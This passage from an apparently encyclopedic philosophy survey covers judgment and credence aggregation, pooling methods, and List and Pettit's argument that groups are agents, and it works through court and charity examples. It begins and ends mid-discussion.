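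For groups of at least three, only oligarchies meet these requirements if and only if the agenda is path-connected and even-number negatable, the same conditions as for yes-or-no judgments. But the oligarchies are much stricter here, because the group believes a proposition if and only if every member of some fixed subgroup is certain of it, with a credence of exactly 1. If the rule must also treat members equally, the group can believe only what all of them are certain of. This second result holds exactly when a chain of conditional entailments leads from each proposition on the agenda to its own negation. A court that voted on the legal rule as well as the facts would have such an agenda, and if its judges had credences of 0.9 and 0.2, it would have no belief about the contract or the breach.

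If the group's beliefs must be complete as well as consistent, no rule remains possible, not even dictatorship, on any agenda where chains lead from some proposition to its negation and back. These chains force the rule to treat the proposition and its negation alike. If every member gives the proposition a credence of 0.5, they all give its negation 0.5 too, so the group must believe both or neither.

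A single person who tries to derive beliefs from credences in this way faces the same obstacle, and Wang and Kim point out that part of their proof also covers a "group" of one. So the gap between the judges' credences and the court's beliefs does not by itself distinguish a group from an individual. Only groups face a conflict between members' *beliefs* and the group's beliefs, which arises even though each member already holds consistent beliefs.

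### The costs of linear pooling

A group might avoid all this by never forming yes-or-no beliefs and acting directly on its average credences. But averaging has its own problems, and the main one concerns evidence. Rational agents normally update by conditionalization, which means that when they learn something, they adopt the credences they previously had on the supposition that it was true. One would expect a group to reach the same credence whether its members update before or after averaging. Statisticians call this requirement external Bayesianity.

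Linear pooling violates it. Suppose a signed document proves that there was a valid contract. If the judges update before their credences are averaged, their credences in the breach stay at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, because they treat the two questions as independent, and the average is 0.67. If the court averages first and then updates, its credence in the breach is 0.39 divided by 0.67, or about 0.59. Liability now requires only a breach, so a court that demanded a probability above 0.6 would find for the plaintiff under the first procedure and for the defendant under the second.

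*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) reports Madansky's 1964 proof that linear pooling satisfies external Bayesianity only if it is dictatorial. External Bayesianity requires that updating on shared evidence before pooling give the same result as updating after pooling. Since only linear pooling satisfies both independence and unanimity preservation, no non-dictatorial method satisfies all three conditions.

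Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the discrepancy is a serious fault. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then a newspaper reports that it did. The one who had expected the win now has the better record and deserves more weight. A theorem by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gives the exact adjustment, in which each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the credence that member gave to what the group has learned. In the court, weights of one third each become 0.45 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.45 for C, because B doubted that there was a contract. With these weights, the average of the judges' updated credences in the breach is 0.585, which equals the court's updated credence.

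This answers the charge of irrationality well, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made averaging attractive. The court's credence in the breach now depends on the judges' earlier views about the contract as well as their current views about the breach.

The problem disappears if the members already agree about how likely the evidence is. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, three people have different credences that a country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers, but all have a credence of 0.7 that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. When they learn that the population is causing this strain, their average credence in the need for new policies rises from 0.57 to 0.67, whether they average before or after updating. Gordienko and colleagues call such learning "fair" because the evidence concerns only matters on which everyone had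 the same opinion. Many groups cannot count on this, since their members disagree about the facts that an investigation is meant to settle.

Linear pooling also makes a group treat things as related when every member thinks they are unrelated. Each judge thinks that the contract and the breach are unrelated, but the court becomes less confident of a breach on learning that there was a contract. Dietrich and List question whether a group must always preserve its members' opinions that two things are unrelated, since such an opinion may be accidental. They find the requirement more plausible when the opinion reflects the members' understanding of what causes what.

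Linear pooling faces two further objections, both about knowledge. A group cannot give a member more weight on questions within that member's expertise, because weights that vary from one proposition to another can make the group's credences incoherent. Averaging also ignores the fact that members may have different evidence. Suppose that three scientists begin with a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis, and that each reaches 0.9 after a separate experiment. The average is 0.9, but someone who knew all three results, and took them to be independent, would have a credence of about 0.999. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as fair to the members, but not as the best use of their information.

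The main alternative to linear pooling is logarithmic (or geometric) pooling. For each possible state of the world, the group raises each member's credence to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. In the contract case, the states are that there was both a contract and a breach, only one of them, or neither. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives the court credences of 0.73 in the contract, 0.73 in the breach and 0.54 in liability. All three are above 0.5, so the court finds the defendant liable, consistently with its findings on the contract and the breach. Linear pooling of the same judges' credences gave a credence of only 0.39 in liability, so the two methods lead to different verdicts.

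Logarithmic pooling satisfies external Bayesianity. If the document proves that there was a contract, the court's credence in the breach is 0.73 whether the judges update before or after pooling. But logarithmic pooling violates independence, because rescaling makes the group's credence in one state depend on the members' credences in the others. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two people who both have a credence of 0.5 that it will not rain, but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the group pools their credences in heavy rain, light rain and no rain, its credence in no rain rises slightly above 0.5. If it pools only their credences in rain and no rain, its credence in no rain stays at 0.5. So, as with premise-based voting, someone has to decide which questions the group should start from.

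### Beliefs and values together

Decision theory explains a rational agent's choices by combining credences with utilities, which are numbers that measure how much the agent values each outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences in them. To have goals and act on them rationally, a group seems to need credences and utilities of its own.

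Suppose a charity's two trustees must decide whether to fund a clinic. Trustee 1 wants to help children and is 90 percent sure that the clinic will mainly treat children. Trustee 2 wants to help elderly people and is 90 percent sure that the clinic will mainly treat elderly people. Each assigns the grant a utility of 1 if it helps the people they care about and −3 if it doesn't, and assigns refusing it a utility of 0.

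| | Credence that it will mainly treat children | Utility if it does | Utility if it mainly treats the elderly | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Trustee 2 | 0.1 | −3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Charity, using averages | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both trustees want to fund the clinic, since each gives the grant an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. But if the charity averages their credences and their utilities, the grant's expected utility is −1, and the charity refuses it. This violates what economists call the ex ante Pareto condition, that a group should prefer one option to another if all its members do.

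Unequal weights help only if they make one trustee almost a dictator. The grant has an expected utility of −1 if the charity gives the trustees' utilities equal weight, whatever it believes, or if it gives their credences equal weight, whatever utilities it adopts. If Trustee 1 has the same weight for beliefs as for values, that weight has to be nearly 90 percent before the charity approves the grant that both trustees want.

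The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They considered groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values depend only on the members' values. They also required the group to adopt any beliefs that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Under these conditions, one member's beliefs must always become the group's.

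Mongin showed in 1995 that the conflict can arise even when beliefs and values are not formed separately. He assumed only that the members and the group each have preferences that fit some probabilities and utilities. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, this means that when members may differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no way of pooling their credences guarantees that the group respects their unanimous preferences.

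The conflict disappears if the members disagree only about the facts. Elkin and Pettigrew describe three donors who all want to produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but disagree about which charities do so. If they average their credences (linear pooling), the group's expected utility for each charity is the average of theirs, so the group always prefers one charity to another when all three do. A corollary of Mongin's theorem is that no other way of forming a single set of group credences guarantees this. Logarithmic pooling, which deals better with evidence, can therefore lead the donors to fund a charity that each of them thinks is the worse choice. A group whose members agree about the facts and average their differing utilities also keeps any preference they all share.

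One can also question the ex ante Pareto condition. The trustees agree only because each expects the other to be disappointed, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. If the clinic mainly treats children, the grant is worth 1 to Trustee 1 and −3 to Trustee 2, and if it mainly treats the elderly, the figures are reversed. Assuming the trustees' utilities are comparable, their combined loss is 2 in either case. An outsider who knew nothing about the clinic would therefore have good reason to advise the charity against the grant. Still, the charity could not justify a refusal to either trustee by appealing to that trustee's own beliefs and values.

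The charity's preference also depends on how the chair asks the question. If the chair asks each trustee only how good the grant would be, both answer 0.6, and the charity approves it. If the chair asks about the patients and the trustees' values separately, the averages favour rejecting it. These two methods correspond to conclusion-based and premise-based voting. The philosopher Matthias Hild showed that more detailed descriptions of the same decision can reverse a group's preference repeatedly. A group could settle the matter by describing every detail that any member cares about, but Elkin and Pettigrew object that no real group could do so, since even deciding whether to take an umbrella involves countless details.

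The phrase "the group's goal" is therefore clearest when the members share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. In other cases it can mean either the option that the members jointly support or the values that would make sense of the group's choices. For the charity, these differ. The trustees may vote unanimously to fund the clinic, but an observer who inferred from the grant that the charity wants to help children would be describing only one trustee, and the trustees would have refused the grant if they had decided by the average of their values.

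The charity could respect both trustees by keeping each one's credences and utilities as a pair and preferring one option to another only if it does better on both pairs. Elkin and Pettigrew report a proof by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that, for two such people, this is the only compromise that satisfies the Pareto condition. The charity would then fund the clinic, but it would have no single goal and no preference between two options whenever its trustees disagreed about them.

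## What a group's attitudes depend on

The charity's decision about the clinic depended on its trustees' beliefs and values and on which questions the chair put to them. Philosophers describe dependence with the word *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The average height of a class, for example, supervenes on the pupils' heights, because the average cannot change unless at least one of those heights does. But the pupils' heights can change without changing the average, if one pupil grows an inch and another is replaced by someone an inch shorter.

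List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, apply this idea to groups. They hold that a group's judgments supervene on its members' contributions, so they see nothing mysterious in group agency. They argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition has to depend on its members' whole judgment sets, which they call set-wise supervenience. In their view, it cannot generally depend only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, a more obvious relation that they call proposition-wise supervenience.

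### Independence under another name

Proposition-wise supervenience is the same requirement as independence. Under both, if every member's judgment on a proposition is the same in two profiles, the group's judgment on it must also be the same.

Proposition-by-proposition supervenience does not require neutrality. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem assumes neutrality as well as independence, so it is too weak to support their 2006 thesis on its own. For example, the theorem does not apply to a court that requires unanimity on every point, because that procedure is not neutral, yet the court's judgments are consistent and supervene proposition by proposition. Supporting the thesis requires the later theorems, which assume independence but not neutrality.

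Set-wise supervenience is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the group's judgments not differ unless some member's judgment set differs. Every aggregation rule satisfies it, including proposition-wise majority voting, because an aggregation rule is by definition a function from the members' judgment sets to the group's.

### Two profiles with the same verdicts

Premise-based voting shows how the two relations come apart. In the original contract case, Judge A rejects only the breach, Judge B rejects only the contract, and the court finds the defendant liable although both of them oppose it. Now suppose that B agrees with A that there was a contract but no breach:

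| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court | Yes | No | No |

The judges' verdicts on liability are no, no and yes in both profiles, but the court finds the defendant liable only in the first, so proposition-wise supervenience fails. Set-wise supervenience still holds because B's judgment set differs between the profiles.

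The failure is limited. The court's findings on the contract and the breach still depend only on the votes on each, and the judges' verdicts remain a good guide to the court's. If at least two judges favour liability, those judges accept both premises, so the court must find the defendant liable. If no judge favours liability, the court cannot find the defendant liable, because each judge accepts at most one premise and the two premises need four votes between them to pass. The judges' verdicts don't settle the court's only when exactly one judge favours liability. This happens in 27 of the 64 possible profiles, and the court finds the defendant liable in six of those. The court therefore agrees with the majority on liability in 58 of the 64 profiles.

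Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, reports that List and Pettit distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A group has weak autonomy if the members' judgments on the conclusion are not sufficient to determine the group's judgment on it, and strong autonomy if they are not even necessary. Under premise-based voting the court has both, since the judges need not vote on liability at all. But strong autonomy, taken literally, is easy to achieve. Even a direct majority vote on liability has it, because the law settles liability once a judge has decided about the contract and the breach, so one could work out the result from the judges' views on those two questions. Only weak autonomy means that proposition-wise supervenience fails.

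### The same members under different rules

The reverse can also happen, with the members' judgments staying the same while the group's change. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, cites List and Pettit's observation that two groups can form different attitudes even though their members' attitudes are identical. The three judges of the contract case could belong to any of four courts:

| Rule | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
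|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the contract, then liability, then the breach | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on the breach, then liability, then the contract | No | Yes | No |
| Accept only what every judge accepts, and otherwise the negation | No | No | No |

In the second and third courts, earlier votes settle the last question. All four rules treat the judges equally, and together they produce every judgment set that the law allows. One therefore cannot rule out any consistent outcome from the judges' views without knowing which rule the court uses.

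Division of labour has the same effect. List and Pettit describe a "distributed premise-based procedure", in which different members decide different premises. Suppose A alone decides whether there was a contract and B alone whether there was a breach. A finds a contract, B finds a breach, and the court holds the defendant liable, although A and B both think the defendant is not liable. If they swap tasks, B finds no contract, A finds no breach, and the court reverses its judgment on every question without anyone changing their mind.

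A group's judgments supervene on its members' judgment sets only if the group's organization is held fixed. That organization includes its aggregation rule, the order in which it takes questions and the assignment of questions to members. Anyone who compares two groups, or wants to know what a group will think after a reorganization, has to consider the organization as well as the members' judgments.

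Even a fixed procedure may not make the group's judgments a function of its members' judgments. The result of a straw vote also depends on the discussion, and the result of a tie-break may depend on a coin toss. Kang notes that real groups may not explicitly use an aggregation function, and that their members may revise their attitudes during the process. This is one half of a dilemma that Kang raises for List and Pettit. Either a group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes, or they are, but the function does not produce attitudes that the group holds as an agent.

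None of this shows that groups depend on anything other than individuals. A court has a premise-based procedure because its judges and clerks follow one, and their following it is as much a fact about individuals as their votes are. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit say that the individual *contributions* fix the group's attitudes, and a contribution can be more than an opinion.

Epstein (2009), in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, rejects even this broad claim. Ontological individualism is the thesis that facts about individuals determine all social facts. Epstein argues that it can be true only if it is weakened until it is equivalent to physicalism, roughly the view that physical facts determine everything. A possible counterexample to individualism is a company whose bylaws make the output of a vote-counting program final. If a fault altered the program, the company would reach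 different judgments even if its members voted and behaved exactly as before. List and Pettit could include the program in the company's organization, but they could no longer say that individuals alone determine the company's attitudes.

### What "irreducible" can mean

Someone who calls a group's attitudes irreducible to its members' attitudes may be making any of these claims:

- The group's attitude to a proposition is not a function of the members' attitudes to that proposition.
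- The group's attitudes are not a function of the members' attitudes at all.
- Nobody has a workable method for deriving the group's attitudes from the members'.
- The group is something over and above its members.
- Some explanations cannot do without the group's attitudes.

The theorems establish the first claim for any group of three or more that meets four conditions: its agenda is path-connected and even-number negatable, it has no dictator, it accepts whatever its members all accept, and it reaches complete and consistent judgments whatever they think. On at least one proposition, such a group's judgment does not supervene on the members' judgments on that proposition. The pair of profiles proves this for premise-based voting, and the theorems extend the result to every other rule that such a group could adopt.

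A group that lacks one of these features may be an exception, such as a committee whose members always line up along one dimension. The result also does not cover degrees of belief. The first claim is about how a group's judgments would vary over all possible profiles, so it can be true of a court that has sided with the majority of its judges in every case so far.

The theorems do not support the second claim, because they concern only aggregation rules and so assume that the group's judgments are a function of its members' judgments. The claim may be true of a group that settles disagreements by discussion or by chance, but showing this requires examining how the group works.

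The third claim is less clear. Kang takes List and Pettit to hold only that group attitudes are not "readily" reducible to individual ones. But the derivation can be very easy. Anyone who knows that a court votes on the premises, and how each judge voted on the contract and the breach, can work out its verdict by counting the votes on those two questions.

The obstacles Kang lists are practical. The group may be large, and outsiders may not know which procedure it uses, which propositions serve as premises or who votes on which of them. But a journalist or regulator would find it just as hard to work out the group's attitudes if it used simple majority voting and kept its votes secret. Some rules, such as the distance-based rule when the agenda is large, are hard to apply even with full information, but the group has to do the same calculation.

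In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Sylvan (2012) argues that a neat reduction may be possible even when a group believes something that few of its members do. The group's belief may consist in attitudes weaker than personal belief that its members have to the same proposition. In the contract case, Judges A and B do not believe that the defendant is liable. Once the court has voted on the premises, however, both may accept liability as the court's position and sign an order for damages. The court's judgment on liability would then exactly match what its judges accept.

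According to Kang, List and Pettit reply that a group can form its beliefs in various ways, and that the members accept a belief only after the group has formed it. This is a good reply if the aim is prediction, since nobody can predict a verdict from the judges' later acceptance of it. It is less effective against Sylvan's claim about what the court's judgment consists in, because something can consist in attitudes that arise late in the process. The theorems cannot settle the matter, because they relate the judgments that go into a rule to the judgments that come out, while Sylvan's claim is about what the members think afterwards.

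As for the fourth claim, a function that turns three judges' findings into a verdict adds nothing new to the three judges, and List and Pettit do not claim otherwise. Kang reports that they call the autonomy of groups epistemological, not ontological. They mean that people who recognize a group as an agent can predict it, criticize it and make demands on it in ways that would be impossible in practice if they attended only to its members. Kang objects that this cannot make a group autonomous, because if its attitudes reduce to its members' attitudes, they do so even if we cannot trace the reduction. The objection works against a claim about what exists, but List and Pettit can accept it if they claim only that it is useful to treat groups as agents.

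### Explanations at the level of the group

The fifth claim concerns explanation. In a review of *Group Agency*, Champagne (2014) argues that List and Pettit contradict themselves by holding both that the members' contributions fix the group's attitudes and that talk of group agents is indispensable. Champagne takes individualism to be just the thesis that one can do without talk of groups.

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, separate the two ideas that Champagne treats as one. They accept that political events result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, but argue that a description of those individuals can omit the property that matters for explaining an event. They also argue that an explanation has to refer to the higher level when a social regularity would persist even if the individual facts that realize it changed.

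Suppose the defendant in the contract case pays damages after the court's verdict. Under premise-based voting, 16 of the 64 profiles lead the court to find the defendant liable. If Judge A had accepted the breach as well as the contract, the court would have reached the same verdict and the defendant would still have paid. The payment therefore depended on the verdict and not on the exact profile of votes. Someone who explained it by listing each judge's findings would include details that made no difference and leave out the fact that 15 other profiles would have had the same result.

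The same test can favour an explanation in terms of individuals. Suppose that Judge A found a valid contract only because of a bribe. Without the bribe, only Judge C would have accepted the contract, and the court would have cleared the defendant. The verdict was not robust to a change in A's vote, so the bribe explains it, and an account that mentioned only the court's finding of a contract and a breach would leave out the bribe. List and Spiekermann accordingly try to distinguish phenomena that require a higher-level explanation from those that permit an individualistic one, with examples from ethnic conflicts, social networks and international relations.

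This answers Champagne's charge of contradiction, since complete dependence on individuals leaves open which facts best explain an event. It does not show that any particular explanation needs the group, which one has to establish case by case. It also does not depend on the impossibility theorems. When a club of five decides a single question by majority vote, 16 of the 32 possible patterns of votes pass the motion. The decision can explain later events just as the court's verdict does, even though the club's judgment is a simple function of its members' judgments on the same question.

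The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes the thesis that explanations that appeal to social phenomena are indispensable from the stronger thesis that some of them need no foundations at the level of individuals. A person can accept the first and reject the second. They would agree that a defendant paid because of the verdict, but would still ask why verdicts lead to payments, and the answer would mention bailiffs, banks and defendants who fear them.

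Explanations of this kind also do not require the higher-level thing to be an agent. A social network can explain why a rumour spread, regardless of who occupies each position in it, but a network has no beliefs or goals. Roth (2014) adds, in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, that if we argue for group minds because they help explain social facts, the argument is only as strong as the social theory that requires them, and that Pettit does not say what that theory is.

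Roth therefore suggests reading Pettit as claiming that group-level consistency is a practical necessity. Members of a political party who want it to achieve something have to keep its policies consistent, whether or not a social scientist needs to mention the party's beliefs. The theorems do bear on this kind of indispensability, because they show that members cannot rely on a separate vote on each question when the agenda is richly connected. Roth cautions that a necessity participants feel is not a guarantee either, since people can deceive themselves about what they are doing together.

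## The argument that groups are agents in their own right

A procedure's results can depart from the votes on each proposition without the group being an agent. If a song contest uses the Borda count to turn jurors' rankings into points, two songs can swap places because some jurors have changed their minds about a third, but this does not make the contest an agent. To show that some groups are agents, List and Pettit therefore need, besides the impossibility theorems, an account of what an agent is and a reason to think that a group can fit it.

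### What makes something an agent

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit define an agent as a system with three features: representational states, which depict how things are; motivational states, which specify how things should be; and the capacity to process these states and intervene in its surroundings when they do not match its motivations. In people, the states are beliefs and desires. List and Pettit also give the example of a simple robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. Because the definition does not mention what the system consists of, they hold that a group is an agent if its organization gives it these features.

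Anything with these features can perform well or badly, and List and Pettit add standards of rationality for judging it. An agent's beliefs should fit the facts, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and it should do what its attitudes require. The workers' firm could violate the first standard by ignoring an engineer's report that the guard does not work, the second by accepting all three premises for buying the guard but refusing to buy it, and the third by deciding to buy the guard and never ordering it. The impossibility theorems concern only inconsistency among the firm's judgments, so a group that avoided it could still be bad at gathering evidence or carrying out its decisions.

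Pettit's requirements for group agency have varied. In the 2003 essay, Pettit called groups that impose the discipline of reason on themselves as a body "social integrates", and argued that they are persons as well as subjects with intentions. Pettit (2023) lists five elements: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorizing a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. The discursive dilemma bears most directly on the voice. Members could try to authorize the majority view on each question, but they might then commit themselves to conflicting courses of action. To have a definite position to commit to, they have to construct a voice in some other way.

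### Predicting a group as if it were a person

Defining agents by their representations and motivations raises the question of when a system really has them. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an agent with beliefs and desires is a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and well by taking what he calls the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. One can also predict what a thing will do by applying physics to its parts or by relying on its design. But to predict a chess program's next move, it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than to trace currents through its circuits.

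Groups seem to pass this test at least sometimes. A shopkeeper may predict that a supermarket chain will cut its prices when a competitor opens nearby, without knowing who its directors are. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, reports that Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's view to groups in this way, arguing that people who explain the social world only through individuals' mental states will miss some of its patterns. List and Pettit similarly say that we can understand a group without tracing its members, just as we understand people without tracing their neurons.

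Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, considers this comparison badly chosen because nobody has a scientific theory that derives a person's thoughts from neurons, whereas social scientists and anthropologists have plausible theories that derive collective behaviour from individuals. Spiegel favours the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account, in which early humans learned to pursue a common goal with a hunting partner, and later humans extended this ability to large groups of strangers who shared conventions. On this view, individuals synchronize their intentions without creating a further agent. Spiegel compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, which is simpler to use than statistical mechanics but reduces to it, and concludes that such talk has only a pragmatic justification.

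The comparison with thermodynamics does not quite support that conclusion, because reducing temperature to the motion of molecules did not show that nothing has a temperature. Dennett would also deny that being usefully predictable as an agent differs from being one, for people as much as for groups. Spiegel's objection therefore works best against someone who claims that group agents exist in a stronger sense than Dennett's.

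But Dennett's view sets a low bar for agency. He was willing to attribute simple beliefs to a thermostat. If a company is an agent only in the sense that a thermostat is, there is little point in reasoning with it or blaming it. The claim that groups are agents becomes more interesting the more an observer can learn by taking the intentional stance toward a group that would be hard to learn from its members. How much an observer can learn this way depends on how groups behave, and Moen argues that the stance is unreliable for groups whose members vote strategically.

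### The argument in steps

List and Pettit never set out their whole argument from the theorems as a list of premises. Flanagan reconstructs it, and it comes to this:

1. When people attribute intentions to groups, they succeed in identifying real ones.
2. If they succeed, the group intentions that they identify are not all both rational and rule-determined.
3. So the group intentions that people identify are not all both rational and rule-determined.
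4. All the group intentions that people identify are rational.
5. So the group intentions that people identify are not all rule-determined.

A group intention is rule-determined if some rule, such as majority voting, produces it from the members' attitudes. It is rational if it fits the group's own beliefs about what would justify the intended act. Flanagan calls step 3 the rationality-reducibility dilemma. Step 5 is the claim that group agency does not reduce to the attitudes of individuals.

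Flanagan adds that the argument relies on a hidden assumption, that people can identify a group intention even if no rule determines it. Flanagan thinks that without this assumption, one cannot infer from step 3 that if all identified group intentions are rational, some are not rule-determined. But the argument is valid without it. By step 3, the intentions are not all both rational and rule-determined, so if they are all rational, some are not rule-determined. The assumption matters because it affects whether the premise in step 4 is true. If people can identify only rule-determined intentions, step 3 implies that some of these intentions are not rational, so step 4 is false.

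Pettit's own version from 2001 is more cautious. He argues that intention requires a minimum of rationality, that a collective reaches that minimum only if it reasons as a body, and that only groups that do so can properly have intentions. This leaves open whether any such groups exist. Flanagan notes that one could accept this argument and conclude that ordinary committees have no intentions at all.

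### Do people identify real group intentions?

Spiegel rejects the first step, in which List and Pettit take a sentence such as "Russia is the aggressor" literally. Spiegel reads it as a convenient way of talking about individuals who wage a war together. Spiegel also suggests another response to the theorems. If a group's votes do not combine into a consistent view, one can say that the group has failed to form one, or relax the conditions on the aggregation rule, before supposing that the group must develop a mind of its own.

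List and Pettit's strongest reason for taking talk of group agents literally is moral. They think that if people could hold only individuals responsible, nobody would answer for some wrongs, and nobody would press badly organized groups to change. Spiegel discusses the penalty of about $5 billion that American regulators imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. Spiegel accepts that it may be practically impossible to trace such violations to particular employees, but replies that nobody controls whom the fine hurts in the end, and that an uninvolved employee may lose a job or an uninvolved investor may lose money because of it.

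Neither the unfairness of some penalties nor the usefulness of penalties shows whether companies have intentions. In admiralty law a claimant can sue a ship, which is a practical way of securing payment and does not imply that ships have intentions. A defender of the first step has to argue that companies, unlike ships, respond to criticism by changing their plans. This is plausible because a company can read a judgment against it, discuss it and rewrite its rules, though a sceptic will say that its managers and lawyers do all of this.

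### Can a group be rational and follow a rule?

The impossibility theorems do not establish the second step, although it is supposed to follow from them. They exclude rules that decide each proposition solely by the votes on that proposition, but they do not exclude premise-based voting, a rule that guarantees that a court's verdict will fit its findings.

Flanagan answers that such rules make a group's attitudes consistent without making them rational, because the group does not reflect. A person who notices a contradiction goes back and forth between the conflicting judgments before deciding which to abandon, whereas a group that always follows its premises has made that decision in advance. This notion of rationality is stricter than the definition above, which only requires an intention to fit the agent's beliefs about what justifies it. A single judge who always decides the issues first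 and derives the verdict from them does not seem irrational.

The straw-vote procedure adds the missing reflection, because the members consider how to restore consistency before they choose. List and Pettit do not present the procedure as an aggregation rule, but in their example the members vote on the possible revisions. Flanagan points out that if the revision with the most votes wins, the procedure is just another aggregation rule that counts one more set of votes. A group that used it could have intentions that were both rational and determined by a rule.

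Flanagan argues, for two reasons, that straw votes do not rescue groups in general. First, when there are three or more possible revisions, majority preferences among them can be circular. In the political party that must drop the tax cut, drop the defence increase or cut other spending, majorities might prefer dropping the tax cut to dropping the defence increase, dropping the defence increase to cutting other spending, and cutting other spending to dropping the tax cut. Second, people do not usually have straw votes in mind when they attribute intentions to groups. When majorities on a court conflict, the judges do not take a further vote on which majority to overrule, and people still say that the court has decided.

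The second step is therefore a generalization about how existing groups decide, and it does not cover a group that adopts straw votes and avoids circular preferences. The step is more secure if "rule" means only a rule that decides each proposition separately, as in the theorems. But the conclusion is then only that proposition-wise supervenience fails, which is true even of a group whose intentions follow from a known rule and its members' full judgment sets.

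Even in this narrower form, the step wrongly treats a group as inconsistent when its voting rule merely fails to guarantee consistency. A court of three that decides every proposition by majority vote contradicts itself only occasionally. Such a court could be an agent by Dennett's test, since the intentional stance does not require perfect rationality of people either. If its judges usually think alike, it may form rational intentions for years by majority voting alone.

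### Can a group speak for itself?

Flanagan mainly objects to the fourth step, on the basis of how people find out what a group intends. We usually learn a person's intentions from that person, who has access to them that nobody else has, without knowing anything about the neurons involved. A spokesman can report what a prime minister intends because the chain of testimony ends with the prime minister, but a group's spokesperson has nobody in that position to consult. A group can speak only through individuals, so someone has to know how its members voted and what decision those votes produce. Because people can work out the group's intention from a list of votes only if they know the group's rule, Flanagan concludes that they can identify only group intentions that are determined by a rule. Given step 3, some of those intentions are not rational.

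One might object that people can tell what a dog wants without testimony. Flanagan replies that behaviour may reveal anger or arousal, but not a decision to ban a drug or offer a contract. This seems too pessimistic about organizations, which leave a lot of evidence. If a supermarket chain buys land, hires staff and applies for licences in another country, its rivals can tell that it intends to open shops there without knowing its board's voting rule. They do have to assume that the people buying the land are acting for the chain, but knowing who may sign a purchase for a company is much less than knowing how its directors' votes became a decision.

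Flanagan more plausibly observes that people attribute decisions to groups whose reasons conflict. The example is *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1949. Congress had allowed citizens of the District of Columbia to sue citizens of the states in federal court, although the Constitution refers to suits between citizens of different "states". The law could be upheld if the District counted as a state for this purpose, or if Congress could use its other powers to open the courts.

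| | Does the District count as a state? | Could Congress use its other powers? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three justices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two justices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four justices | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The justices voted five to four to uphold the law, although seven of them rejected one ground for it and six rejected the other. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Yet lawyers say without hesitation that the Court upheld the law.

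List and Pettit could reply that the Court voted only on the outcome, so it had no beliefs about the two grounds that could conflict with its decision. The Court would then be consistent, but none of its beliefs would support its decision, so it would still not be rational by Flanagan's definition. Flanagan infers that group intentions need to meet only minimal conditions, such as transitivity. People do hesitate to say what a group wants when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A tally of the votes on the options would reveal this cycle, but not a conflict among reasons.

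A better defence of List and Pettit is that they are not committed to the fourth step as it stands. In the passage Flanagan quotes to support that step, they say that people treat a group as an agent exactly when they would criticise it for contradicting itself or being otherwise irrational. That makes rationality a standard people hold group agents to, not a property that every group intention has. Frankfurter's complaint fits this reading well, since he treats the Court as a body that should have had a reason.

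On this reading, the fifth step no longer follows, because it requires group intentions that are actually rational. It still follows, as a practical matter, that a group that wants to meet the standard on connected questions cannot rely on a separate vote on each. It can meet the standard by voting on the premises or holding straw votes. Both are rules in Flanagan's sense, so the group can be a rational agent without being irreducible in that sense.

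### Is realism about groups redundant?

List and Pettit call their view non-redundant realism. They contrast it with the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, in which a group is an agent when its members authorize someone to speak and act for all of them. They regard this as a redundant form of realism, because one can state every fact about such a group by describing its members and their spokesperson.

Sylvan argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* that List and Pettit have not shown that their realism differs from the redundant kind. List and Pettit start from two facts: a group agent must often believe things that few of its members believe, and its belief in one proposition often depends on its members' attitudes to others. Sylvan thinks "depends" is ambiguous. The judges' findings on the contract and the breach may lead the court to believe that the defendant is liable, but that belief consists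 in the judges' accepting liability for the court's purposes. Members accept a proposition in this sense when they rely on it in acting for the group, whatever they privately believe.

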